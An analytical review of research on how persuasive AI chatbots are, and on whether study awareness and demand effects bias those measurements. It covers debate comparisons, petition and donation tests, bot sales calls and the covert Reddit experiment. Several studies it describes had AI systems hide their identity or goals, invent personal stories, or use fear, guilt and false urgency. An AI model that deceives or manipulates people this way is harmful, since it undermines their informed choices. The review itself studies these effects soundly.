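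More recent tests have examined outcomes closer to attitude change. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) gave 2,254 people on Prolific either the study's hypothesis or no information. One experiment was about sharing money, another was about a moral dilemma, and the third tried to change attitudes towards a group of people. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they thought the researchers expected, but had no detectable effect on their choices, judgements or attitudes. In *Experimental Evidence That Demand Characteristics Do Not Play a Dominant Role*, Nudler, Zvi and colleagues tested the tendency to like things more after seeing them alongside pleasant ones. This effect hardly changed when the researchers told people to expect it, or even when they told them to expect the opposite.

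A broader review, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, did find a demand effect. It combined 252 results from 52 studies that had told participants what to expect. On average, this moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.12 to 0.31). A standard deviation was about 25 points in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with the campaign chatbot, so an effect of this size would be about 5 points on a similar slider.

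Effects vary widely around that average. The review predicts that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89 standard deviations, or roughly −11 to 22 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of cues would push people away from the hypothesis, and slightly more than a quarter would add 10 points or more. The three null results from Prolific fit within this range. They suggest that demand effects are small among experienced online participants, the group most AI persuasion studies recruit, but three experiments can't show that they are small for every topic and procedure.

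The procedure matters because persuasion studies ask the same question before and after the conversation, which Orne thought was itself a strong hint. According to *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss this worry, and many others have since cited them to justify asking twice. But their conclusion came from six experiments on people who take a lot of surveys. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) point out that researchers in their field pay less attention to demand because they assume computerised procedures are immune to some of it. Using a computer does remove cues from an experimenter's tone of voice, but a persuasive chatbot still states the wanted answer in nearly every message.

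The direct test can't detect a demand effect, however strong, if nearly everyone in an AI persuasion study has already worked out which answer the researchers expect, because telling them will change nothing. The test of AI labels had the same problem, since 98 per cent of the unlabelled group already knew they were talking to an AI.

### Pushing answers in both directions

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth avoid this problem by also telling some participants that the researchers expect the opposite result. If participants are already giving high answers to please the researchers, telling them that low answers are expected should push their answers below what they would naturally say. Telling others that high answers are expected should push theirs above it. The natural answer then lies between the two.

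The same reasoning gives limits for the difference between two groups. Write a⁺ for a group's average answer when its members read that the researchers expect high answers, and a⁻ for its average when they expect low ones:

a⁻(AI) − a⁺(control) ≤ true effect ≤ a⁺(AI) − a⁻(control)

The lower limit comes from pushing the AI group down and the control group up, which is the worst case for the claim that the AI persuaded anyone. The upper limit comes from doing the reverse.

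De Quidt and colleagues tested a weak and a strong cue on about 19,000 people across 11 standard tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. In the weak cue, the researchers said they expected participants to do more, or less, than they normally would. The gap between people cued to do more and people cued to do less averaged 0.13 standard deviations and ranged from almost zero to 0.29 across tasks. With the strong cue, which began "You will do us a favor if", the gap averaged about 0.6 and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06.

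Suppose an AI persuasion study finds a 10-point effect, with the AI group finishing at 60 and the control group at 50. Suppose also that a standard deviation is 25 points and that the cues push answers up and down equally. A gap of 0.13 standard deviations is then about 3.2 points, and a gap of 0.6 is 15 points.

| Cue | AI group, pushed down and up | Control group, pushed down and up | Limits on the true effect |
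|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | 10 points observed |
| Weak | 58.4 and 61.6 | 48.4 and 51.6 | 6.8 to 13.2 |
| Strong | 52.5 and 67.5 | 42.5 and 57.5 | −5 to 25 |

With the weak cues, at least two thirds of the measured effect is real, but with the strong cues, all of it could be demand. The method only works if the cue is at least as informative as the clues already in the study, so which row to believe depends on how clearly the study has already revealed the answer researchers want. De Quidt and colleagues think a direct statement of the hypothesis is informative enough in most experiments. It may not be in a persuasion study, where one sentence saying that the researchers expect *lower* support is set against nine minutes of argument for the policy. Participants who are used to cover stories might also not believe the sentence.

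Still, the strong row is probably far too pessimistic, because ordinary persuasion studies don't ask participants to move the slider as a favour. Responses to such requests also vary. When Winichakul and colleagues asked students, as a favour, to give lower answers than usual, the students still valued a one-in-ten chance of winning 10 dollars at 1.74 dollars, compared with 1.87 across all groups. Having real money at stake may have made the students less willing to comply, but de Quidt and colleagues found that people responded to cues about equally in real and hypothetical choices. That finding weakens the theoretical expectation that a slider with no consequences is especially easy to distort.

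The method also assumes that few people do the opposite of what researchers want. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by having people do the same task twice, the second time with a strong cue. About 65 per cent moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent did not move, and 5 per cent moved the other way. People in a persuasion study might be more contrary, since some will not want to look gullible.

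A developer could apply the method to its own chatbot instead of borrowing figures from investment games. It would need two groups that talk to the persuasive AI and two that talk about dogs, with one group in each pair cued to give higher ratings and the other cued to give lower ones. With 500 people per group, the margin of error on each limit would be about 3 points, or less if the researchers adjusted for participants' first ratings. The developer could also give the same cue to an AI group and a control group, so that both have a similar idea of what the researchers want. De Quidt and colleagues tried several such corrections in an experiment on whether pay makes people work harder, and all the corrected estimates were within 10 per cent of the uncorrected one.

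The upper limit matters more to the developer because it allows for participants who deliberately under-reported how much their views changed. But it does not allow for those who really were harder to persuade because they knew they were in a study, which the cues do not change. A later review by de Quidt and colleagues recommends relying on good design first and calculating such limits where doubts remain.

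### An AI against human experts

Researchers can also deal with differential demand by choosing a better comparison group. People who have heard a human argue for a policy can tell which answer the researchers want as well as people who have heard an AI argue for it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran this comparison with researchers from Oxford and elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues reported the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, who did not know whether they would be talking to a human or an AI. In the first three, the topic was one of ten British policies. The AI models had instructions to persuade with information, and the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

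The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since most groups competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and did an average of eight hours of paid research. Many later returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said instead.

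| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | Further shift achieved by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

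These figures limit how much of the AI's effect could come from participants' wish to please the researchers. Online workers' arguments moved people by 4.7 points in total, and the AI's moved them by 12.9 in the same comparison. If the wish to please adds the same number of points whoever makes the argument, and the workers' arguments didn't push people the other way, then it added at most 4.7 points to the AI's effect. At least 8.2 points would then be a real change.

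The assumption of equal demand could be wrong, though, because the AI made a better case. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger. Anyone who graded the argument instead of giving their own opinion would have exaggerated the AI's lead, even if they weren't trying to please anyone.

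The researchers also tested a slower AI that wrote messages of human length. It moved people 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI and did no better than the coached debaters. Both versions argued for the same policies, so participants could guess equally well which answer the researchers wanted. The unrestricted AI's extra 4.2 points therefore came from the speed and amount of its argument, which either persuaded people or impressed them. A survey long after the conversation could help show which, since people who have mostly forgotten an argument are unlikely to be rating its quality.

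### What was left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. Of the participants in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated their policies again, most about ten months after the conversation and some after five. For the resurveyed conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans' (0.5 to 2.4).

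Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain if participants were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is a good argument against the claim that *none* of the change was real. A person who moved a slider in November to be helpful has little reason to remember doing so the following September, let alone to do it again.

The follow-up is much weaker evidence of how much of the original 12.9 points was real. All of it may have been real, and people lost 85 per cent of it as they forgot the arguments and heard others. Or perhaps only 4 points were real, about half of that survived, and the other 8.9 points were only politeness. Either explanation would leave 1.9 points at the follow-up. The comparison with the online workers makes the second less likely, but the follow-up cannot rule it out.

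The follow-up provides some evidence that the AI's lead did not come from participants grading its arguments. If it had, the AI's effect should have shrunk by a larger share than the humans' effect once the arguments were no longer fresh. Instead, the AI's effect kept 14 per cent of its original size and the humans' effect kept 5 per cent, although these estimates are too imprecise for the difference to mean much.

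Even the remaining 1.9 points may partly reflect demand effects. The same research team asked the same three questions, and people who remembered their earlier answers may have wanted to appear consistent. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, though they found no sign that differences in who returned explained the AI's lead.

An earlier survey would be more informative about the original effect, because people forget gradually, whereas politeness towards a researcher should disappear as soon as they answer what looks like someone else's survey. If an effect of 13 points were still 11 points the next day in an apparently unrelated questionnaire, very little of it could have been politeness, but if it had fallen to 4 points, most of it probably was politeness.

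### Money and signatures

Another check is to make pleasing the researcher cost participants money. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a 1-pound bonus to the charity Save the Children. Beforehand, they talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity, or to an AI about an unrelated subject.

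Compared with the control group, the AI raised the share of the bonus that participants donated by 21.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. Both asked for money for the same cause. If participants felt the same pressure to give in both groups, that pressure accounts for at most 6.6 points of the AI's effect, and at least 14.7 points came from something the AI did better than the canvassers.

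Giving is an imperfect test because it is among the behaviours most sensitive to demand. When de Quidt and colleagues had people share money with a stranger, those who read the weak cue to give less gave 17 per cent less than those who read the weak cue to give more. With the strong cues, the gap was 42 per cent. For someone who would otherwise give 50 pence, those gaps amount to 8 or 9 pence and 21 pence. Ordinary hints about what the researchers expected are therefore unlikely to explain all of the AI's effect, but an outright request for a favour could have produced an effect about as large.

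About four and a half months later, the participants received another pound and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the participants gave this time. This does not show that the first donations were insincere, since people often give only when someone asks. The control group also started with only 341 people, so the follow-up could easily have missed a difference of a few pence.

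*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, which tested whether an AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. The researchers assigned each of 14,779 UK adults a petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, voting reform or the treatment of pigs, and instructed the AI to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic such as recycling.

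The instructions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for raising support for the petition, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the techniques increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment.

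Those correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few strategies. A rough calculation gives a plausible range of −0.6 to 0.8 for the first, which includes a fairly strong relationship. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. The finding that facts performed poorly is more convincing because it comes from a direct comparison between strategies.

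Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already had. Because the two measures seem to reflect changes in different people, they don't show that the signatures were sincere and the attitude ratings were not. Hackenburg and colleagues explain the pattern as the difference between changing minds and mobilising people who already agree. A demand effect could produce the same pattern in the signatures, because someone who already likes a petition loses very little by signing it to be helpful.

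Developers cannot infer a model's effect on behavior from its effect on attitudes, or the reverse. A model trained or instructed to shift people's slider ratings less might be just as good at getting them to act, and a test that measured only attitudes would not detect this.

### Being watched while acting

People who sign a petition or donate money during a study are still acting as participants. The researchers chose the petition, supplied the money and made the request straight after the conversation, so a participant could reasonably treat signing as the next step of the task. Orne's volunteers added up numbers for hours with much less encouragement. The control participants had just talked about recycling or artificial sweeteners, so they had less reason to think anyone expected them to sign.

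Privacy affects how much people give. De Quidt and colleagues compared their results with five earlier experiments on sharing money. Four had varied how anonymous the participants were, and the fifth, in Sierra Leone, had varied whether a white foreigner was present. On average, these changes altered giving by about 21 per cent. If everyone would have given 21 per cent less to Save the Children in private, the AI's effect there would be 16.8 pence instead of 21.3. The correction would be larger if being observed mattered more to people whom the AI had just asked for money.

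The stakes were also low. Participants gave away part of a pound they had received that day, and signing a petition takes a minute. People who would do either to be agreeable might refuse to transfer their savings or change their vote, so the donation results can't be assumed to hold for fraud or elections. Some participants could also hold back because researchers were watching, as in Almog's experiment with blurred images.

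Researchers could follow up actions that participants no longer connect with the study. A petition's sponsor knows which signatories unsubscribe from its emails the next day and which later donate their own money through its website. With permission to link those records, researchers could find out how many of the extra signatures led to continued support. But participants would have to give that permission, and asking for it would tell them that researchers planned to check their later behavior.

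## Evidence from people who did not know they were being studied

In a field experiment, researchers change something in people's ordinary lives and record what they do, often without telling them. If consented studies greatly understate how persuasive AI can be, field experiments seem a good place to look for the larger effect.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

The best-known example is the University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a symbol called a delta to replies that make them reconsider.

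*Can AI Change Your View?* reports an experiment in which accounts run by the researchers commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025 without revealing that an AI had written the comments. The system skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the rest to one of three kinds of comment. For generic comments, the AI saw only the post. For personalised comments, another model first read up to 100 earlier contributions by the post's author and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. "Community-aligned" comments came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

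| Author of the comment | Comments that won a delta | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2 to 3% |

After the researchers revealed the experiment, the forum's moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reported. The team then decided not to publish the study, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

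Some of the accounts posted invented life stories. The Decoder describes one that claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault and another that claimed to have been a surrogate mother. Consented studies rarely test this kind of deception, so the experiment may have captured a form of persuasion those studies miss. But the write-up gives no separate success rate for comments with invented stories, so it is unclear how much the stories helped.

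### Why the Reddit results can't settle the question

The AI comments did three to six times as well as the human ones, but the researchers randomised posts only among the three kinds of AI comment, not between AI and human comments. The human figure covers the direct replies that members chose to write, including hasty ones, whereas each AI comment was selected from 16 drafts.

The human figure is also a rate per comment, which makes the forum's members look harder to persuade than they are. If 30 people reply to a post and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of winning a delta, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60 per cent.

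Experienced members are a fairer comparison for the AI. Its generic comments succeeded more often than those of about 96 per cent of the regular commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas. Careless human replies therefore can't explain the whole gap, although these experts still chose which posts to answer.

The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had been deleted, leaving 478 for analysis. If unconvinced authors were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rates are too high. In the worst case, where none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, only about 7 per cent of the AI comments would have succeeded. A wider count in The Decoder is similar, at 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or 8 per cent. Both figures are still above the human rate, though deletions might have inflated that too.

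The people who wrote the posts were also unusual targets, because they had asked strangers to challenge their views. The forum expects them to acknowledge good arguments, and they award deltas in public, so a delta could be a courtesy. It could also mark anything from a small concession to a complete reversal. Posters who did not know about the research could not have been trying to please a researcher, but they could still have wanted to look open-minded in front of other members.

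Even without these problems, the experiment couldn't show how awareness changes persuasion, because it had no aware group. The researchers would have needed to give some randomly chosen authors the same comments with a note about the experiment. Without that group, we can't tell whether aware authors would have awarded deltas to 5 per cent of the comments or 25 per cent. According to the write-up, no member raised the possibility that an AI had written the comments, so most of them were probably unaware of the AI as well as the research.

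### Sales calls from a bot

Companies can vary what customers learn about a caller without telling them they are in a study. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) reported such an experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Each customer received a call from a human or a voice bot offering to renew a loan. Bots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

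This is far larger than any effect of identity disclosure in the consented studies, but it doesn't necessarily mean customers resisted the bot's arguments. Suppose 20 in 100 customers would buy from a bot that doesn't identify itself. If disclosure makes 80 of the 100 hang up immediately, and the remaining 20 are as easy to persuade as before, four will buy. Purchases will have fallen by 80 per cent entirely because fewer customers heard the offer.

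Consented studies would miss most of this effect because participants are paid to stay to the end. An AI label could therefore have almost no effect in a paid chat but a very large one on an unexpected phone call, even if people judge the arguments the same way in both.

According to the summary of results in *Frontiers*, accounting for hang-ups did not change the conclusion, so immediate hang-ups are unlikely to fully explain it. Customers also thought the disclosed bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, which suggests that some of them discounted what it said. But disclosure also made the calls much shorter, and a customer who politely declines after 20 seconds has heard less of the offer than one who listens for a minute. Comparing only the customers who stayed on the line would not solve this problem, because people who keep talking to a bot are probably more interested in the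 loan.

The result also appeared three years before ChatGPT, when few people had ever talked with a machine. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure had a smaller negative effect among customers who had used AI before, and far more people have used it now. The effect was also smaller when disclosure came later in the call, after the bot had had time to make its case.

### Newer callers and shop assistants

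A later experiment found a smaller negative effect of disclosure. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a voice bot call 11,000 lorry drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing the bot's identity at the start reduced the probability that a driver responded by about 11 per cent. Adding filler words and interjections to make the bot sound more human could offset this reduction.

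The difference between 11 and 80 per cent doesn't show that people have become more comfortable with bots. A driver has more reason to listen to an offer of work than a customer does to an offer of a loan, and responding to a call is a smaller step than buying something. Judging by the article's reference number, the journal appears to have received it in 2022, so the calls probably predate ChatGPT as well.

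*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on whether people hang up on an AI or listen and resist. A Chinese lender randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to human callers, and others to an AI for the first four days of calls. The AI's synthetic voice was easy to recognise as a machine's. In the first call they answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds than on a human. But their conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter on average, and the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Borrowers who promised to pay were also less likely to keep the promise if they had made it to the AI.

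By the fifth day, the lender had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money from the AI group. Human callers then took over, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but hardly narrowed over the next 11 months. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine. That may not explain the whole difference, because the AI was also worse at the job. It sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and replied from a script. The cases date from 2021 and 2022, and a current model would handle excuses much better.

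Much larger trials now use modern language models, but companies with a commercial interest in the results run some of them. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a sales chatbot made by Tannenbaum's own company, on 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites. The software randomly assigned each visitor to see no sales chatbot, Javo, or a similar chatbot that used a general-purpose model. Both chatbots introduced themselves as AI shopping assistants. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent (interval 5 to 15), including visitors who never opened the chat.

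On the twenty sites that also had human sales staff, 11.26 per cent of the people who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who chatted with a human. The openly labelled AI thus matched human staff, a very different result from the collapse in sales in 2019. But no group had an unlabelled chatbot, so the label may still have reduced sales, with a better model making up for the loss. Visitors also chose whether to chat, and those willing to talk to an AI may have been readier to buy. Some of the extra revenue probably came from useful answers about products or delivery, which people would want even if no one were trying to persuade them.

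These experiments differ in what people knew:

| Setting | Knew about the research | Knew they were dealing with an AI | Knew someone wanted to influence them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forum | No | No | Yes, they had asked for it |
| Loan offers by phone | No | Varied at random | Yes |
| Calls to lorry drivers | No | Varied at random | Probably |
| Debt collection | No | Probably, if the AI called | Yes |
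| Shopping websites | Probably not | Yes, if they saw a chatbot | Probably |

None of the experiments varied whether people knew they were being studied, so none can show whether that knowledge makes people harder to persuade. In most of them, people also had at least some idea that they were being persuaded, since a borrower who gets a call about an overdue debt knows what the caller wants. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* describes five further field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls, but they compared features of the voice, such as its emotional tone and apparent age.

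### Why effects shrink outside the survey

Persuasion effects are usually smaller in ordinary life than in experiments, whereas we would expect larger effects in ordinary life if taking part in research made people much harder to persuade.

In *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change* (1959), the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments found larger persuasion effects than surveys. In many experiments, a third to a half of the audience changed their opinions, while a well-known study of an election campaign found that the campaign changed the political position of only about 5 per cent of people. Hovland thought both results could be right. People in an experiment have to sit through the whole message, but at home they mostly choose messages they already agree with. Experimenters also picked topics on which opinions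 could move, measured the change soon afterwards, and often worked in classrooms, where the teacher's authority could make a message more persuasive.

All of these differences make messages look more persuasive in experiments, but only the last has much to do with participants knowing they are being studied. Hovland did not estimate how much each contributed. But if nine out of ten people never see a campaign's message, low exposure alone could reduce the share of people affected from half of an experiment's audience to 5 per cent of the public.

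Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared survey experiments with real government announcements on the same topics, Medicare and immigration. In the surveys, giving people the information changed their knowledge and attitudes. The real announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. They did affect people who had come across the same facts in the news, but these effects were smaller than in the surveys and sometimes went in the opposite direction.

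Lack of exposure therefore explains why the public as a whole did not change, but not why people who had seen the news changed less than survey participants. Study awareness might explain part of that difference, if participants tried to give the answers the researchers seemed to want. Attention might also explain part of it, because newspaper readers have other stories to read and nobody asks for their opinion a minute later.

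*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments of political campaigns. Its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate Americans choose in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day did have an effect when it was measured immediately, but the effect faded. In unusual cases, campaigns also persuaded voters by identifying those who were persuadable and attacking a candidate who held unpopular positions.

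Voters who open the door to a canvasser have not signed up for a persuasion study, so this evidence counts against the idea that people become easy to persuade once they are outside a laboratory. It is less informative about AI, because the voters could see that a campaign wanted their vote, most had a party preference, and they had already heard a great deal about the candidates. A leaflet or a short visit also contains far less argument than a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot.

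Some of the gap between results in experiments and in ordinary life is unrelated to the participants. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges (small changes such as simpler letters or reminders) reported in academic journals with those tested by two large American "nudge units" that work with governments. The nudges in journals raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for those from the nudge units.

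Selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounted for about 70 per cent of that difference. Suppose 20 teams each run a small trial of a nudge that really adds 2 points. By chance, some will find 8 points and others nothing. If journals publish mainly the striking results, readers will conclude that the nudge adds about 8 points, even though the participants behaved no differently from people elsewhere. Differences in the types of nudge accounted for most of the remaining gap, so participants' awareness of being studied can explain little of the difference.

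Selective publication is probably a smaller problem in the main studies of AI persuasion, because many had thousands of participants and the researchers published their plans in advance. Attention and self-selection are harder to rule out.

### Who volunteers

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a short conversation moved people's preferences by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations had much larger effects in Canada and Poland.

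One reviewer objected that participants knew they were talking to an AI and still chose to spend several minutes doing so, which might make them more open to its arguments than other voters. Another asked who had dropped out, since people who stay may be more receptive to AI. In response, Lin and colleagues added a warning that survey volunteers who choose to take part in AI studies may show larger effects than people who do not. They also pointed out that supporters of the opposing candidate, who moved most, would be hard to attract to a campaign's chatbot.

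Their results suggest that selection could bias estimates in either direction. Chatbots had larger effects on people who trusted AI and smaller effects on people who were more involved in politics. A study that attracts people who trust AI would therefore overestimate the effect on the public, and one that attracts people who are involved in politics would underestimate it. The effects remained significant among people with little trust in AI, so trust was not the only reason the chatbots worked.

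Random assignment cannot correct for this kind of selection, because the study measures the effect only on the people who join and stay.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this problem in their comparison of AI with human experts. The AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, defined by traits such as political views. That makes it less likely that an unusual mix of participants produced the result, but all the subgroups consisted of people who had joined a survey panel.

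### Who replies

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps. People must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments guarantee that participants receive the message and measure only whether they accept it.

In the first experiment, 5,198 people on Prolific either watched a video or talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. It raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with a video on an unrelated subject. The chatbot told some participants that it was a human and others that it was an AI. This made no detectable difference to its persuasive effect, though the data are consistent with a difference of up to about 18 per cent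 of that effect in either direction.

The researchers then tried to attract people who were not already taking surveys. They spent about $200 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. In another campaign, they offered people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advert, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

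In the paid experiment, the chatbot's effect after five weeks was equivalent to winning over about 5 people in 100. If the chatbot worked equally well on the people who answered the advert, showing the advert to 10,000 people would win over about 4 of them. Almost all of this difference comes from people not replying to the advert. None of it comes from awareness, because the calculation assumes that the conversation works equally well in both settings.

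Chen and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that the paid participants from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than even the few people who answered an advert on Meta. Self-selection seems to explain this difference, but the researchers could not estimate its size because they did not measure the attitudes of the people from Meta.

The researchers also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a persuasive video's effect in a survey would remain if it were shown as a YouTube advert that viewers cannot skip. The median guess was 14 per cent, but individual guesses ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. The researchers' conclusions depend heavily on which guess they use.

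Chen and colleagues chose the lowest guess for the video and made no reduction for the chatbot. On those assumptions, persuading one voter costs $100 by video and $48 to $74 by chatbot. With the median guess, the video's cost falls to about $7, far less than the chatbot's.

Chen and colleagues found that the chatbots of 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as campaign adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer ones were more persuasive in survey experiments, but greater persuasiveness alone would not make strangers respond to an advert.

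### How awareness could hide in the gap

A smaller effect in ordinary life does not show whether consent changes how easily people are persuaded. Suppose a video moves attentive survey participants by 10 points. If only 30 per cent of people at home watch it properly, and distractions halve its effect on them, the average effect at home is 1.5 points. That is 15 per cent of the survey result, which is close to the experts' median guess, even though awareness plays no part in this example.

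If wariness had removed a fifth of the effect in the survey, equally attentive people who suspected nothing would have moved by 12.5 points, and the average effect at home would be about 1.9 points. A researcher who compared only the survey's 10 points with the 1.9 points at home might conclude that consent had exaggerated the effect, when it had reduced it. The 0.4-point difference that awareness makes at home would be too small for most field experiments to detect.

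To measure the effect of study awareness, researchers would have to vary it among people who receive the same message and pay similar attention. Political campaigns offer one possible setting, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that they already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Once voters had replied, a campaign could tell a randomly chosen half of them that a university was studying the conversation. Researchers could later measure everyone's views in a separate poll.

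Because the notice would come after the first reply, it could not change who started talking. It could still make people leave early, so the researchers would need to analyze everyone who had replied, not just those who finished. If the informed voters changed their views less, the researchers could check how much of the difference came from shorter conversations, although they could not fully separate this from the effect of awareness itself. The comparison would show how much knowing about the study matters among people who had not volunteered for one, but the uninformed half would take part without having agreed to.

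## Consented studies that conceal the AI's purpose

Researchers can get consent for a study while concealing the AI's purpose. Participants then know they are in a study but may not realise that anyone wants to persuade them. They therefore resemble unaware targets more than they would if they had read that a chatbot would argue for a policy.

The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* distinguishes deception, which is deliberately giving participants false or misleading information, from incomplete disclosure, which is withholding the study's true purpose or some other aspect of it. The consent form for the UK experiments on political persuasion left out the AI's goal, which is incomplete disclosure. Google DeepMind's studies of manipulation used deception by telling participants things that were untrue.

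### Testing a platform that did not exist

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, participants believed they were trying out an early version of an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between two fictitious funds, one steady and one riskier, discussed the choice with the AI for at least five exchanges, and then divided the money again. In the health studies, participants were supposedly testing a health platform and chose between two fictitious supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked within 20 minutes but left some users groggy and another that took over an hour but had few side effects. In the policy studies, participants were asked to learn about a real question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition.

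The AI always had the hidden goal of promoting one of the two options. One version was also instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, and another was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. The control group read six information cards, which also favoured one side.

Because the cards were one-sided, the difference between the groups measures how much more a conversation with the AI achieved than a short piece of advocacy, not the AI's whole effect. But the cards left the control group with much the same idea as the AI group about which answer the researchers wanted, as the human persuaders did in the comparison with expert debaters, so differential demand should be small.

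Participants also made choices about real bonus money. In the policy studies, they could give up some of a guaranteed bonus (£3 in the UK) to support a campaign group. In the health studies, they could exchange part of the bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement. In the finance studies, they could stake an extra pound or dollar on their chosen strategy, which a replay of past markets would supposedly double, halve or leave unchanged. The campaign groups did not exist and no investment took place. The researchers did not let participants leave the browser window, to stop them looking up the groups. Everyone finished with a debriefing and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood it.

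The published questionnaire had no question about whether participants had guessed the AI's goal. Participants did rate their agreement that the AI had given them "a balanced and objective perspective", averaging between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 in the policy and finance studies. Many people in those studies seem not to have noticed that the AI was taking a side. In the health studies, agreement averaged about 2.5.

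### Large effects in finance, small ones in health

The percentages below come from the published counts and combine the three countries. The rows on switching include only people who initially supported the opposite side to the AI or the cards.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI instructed to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money for a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
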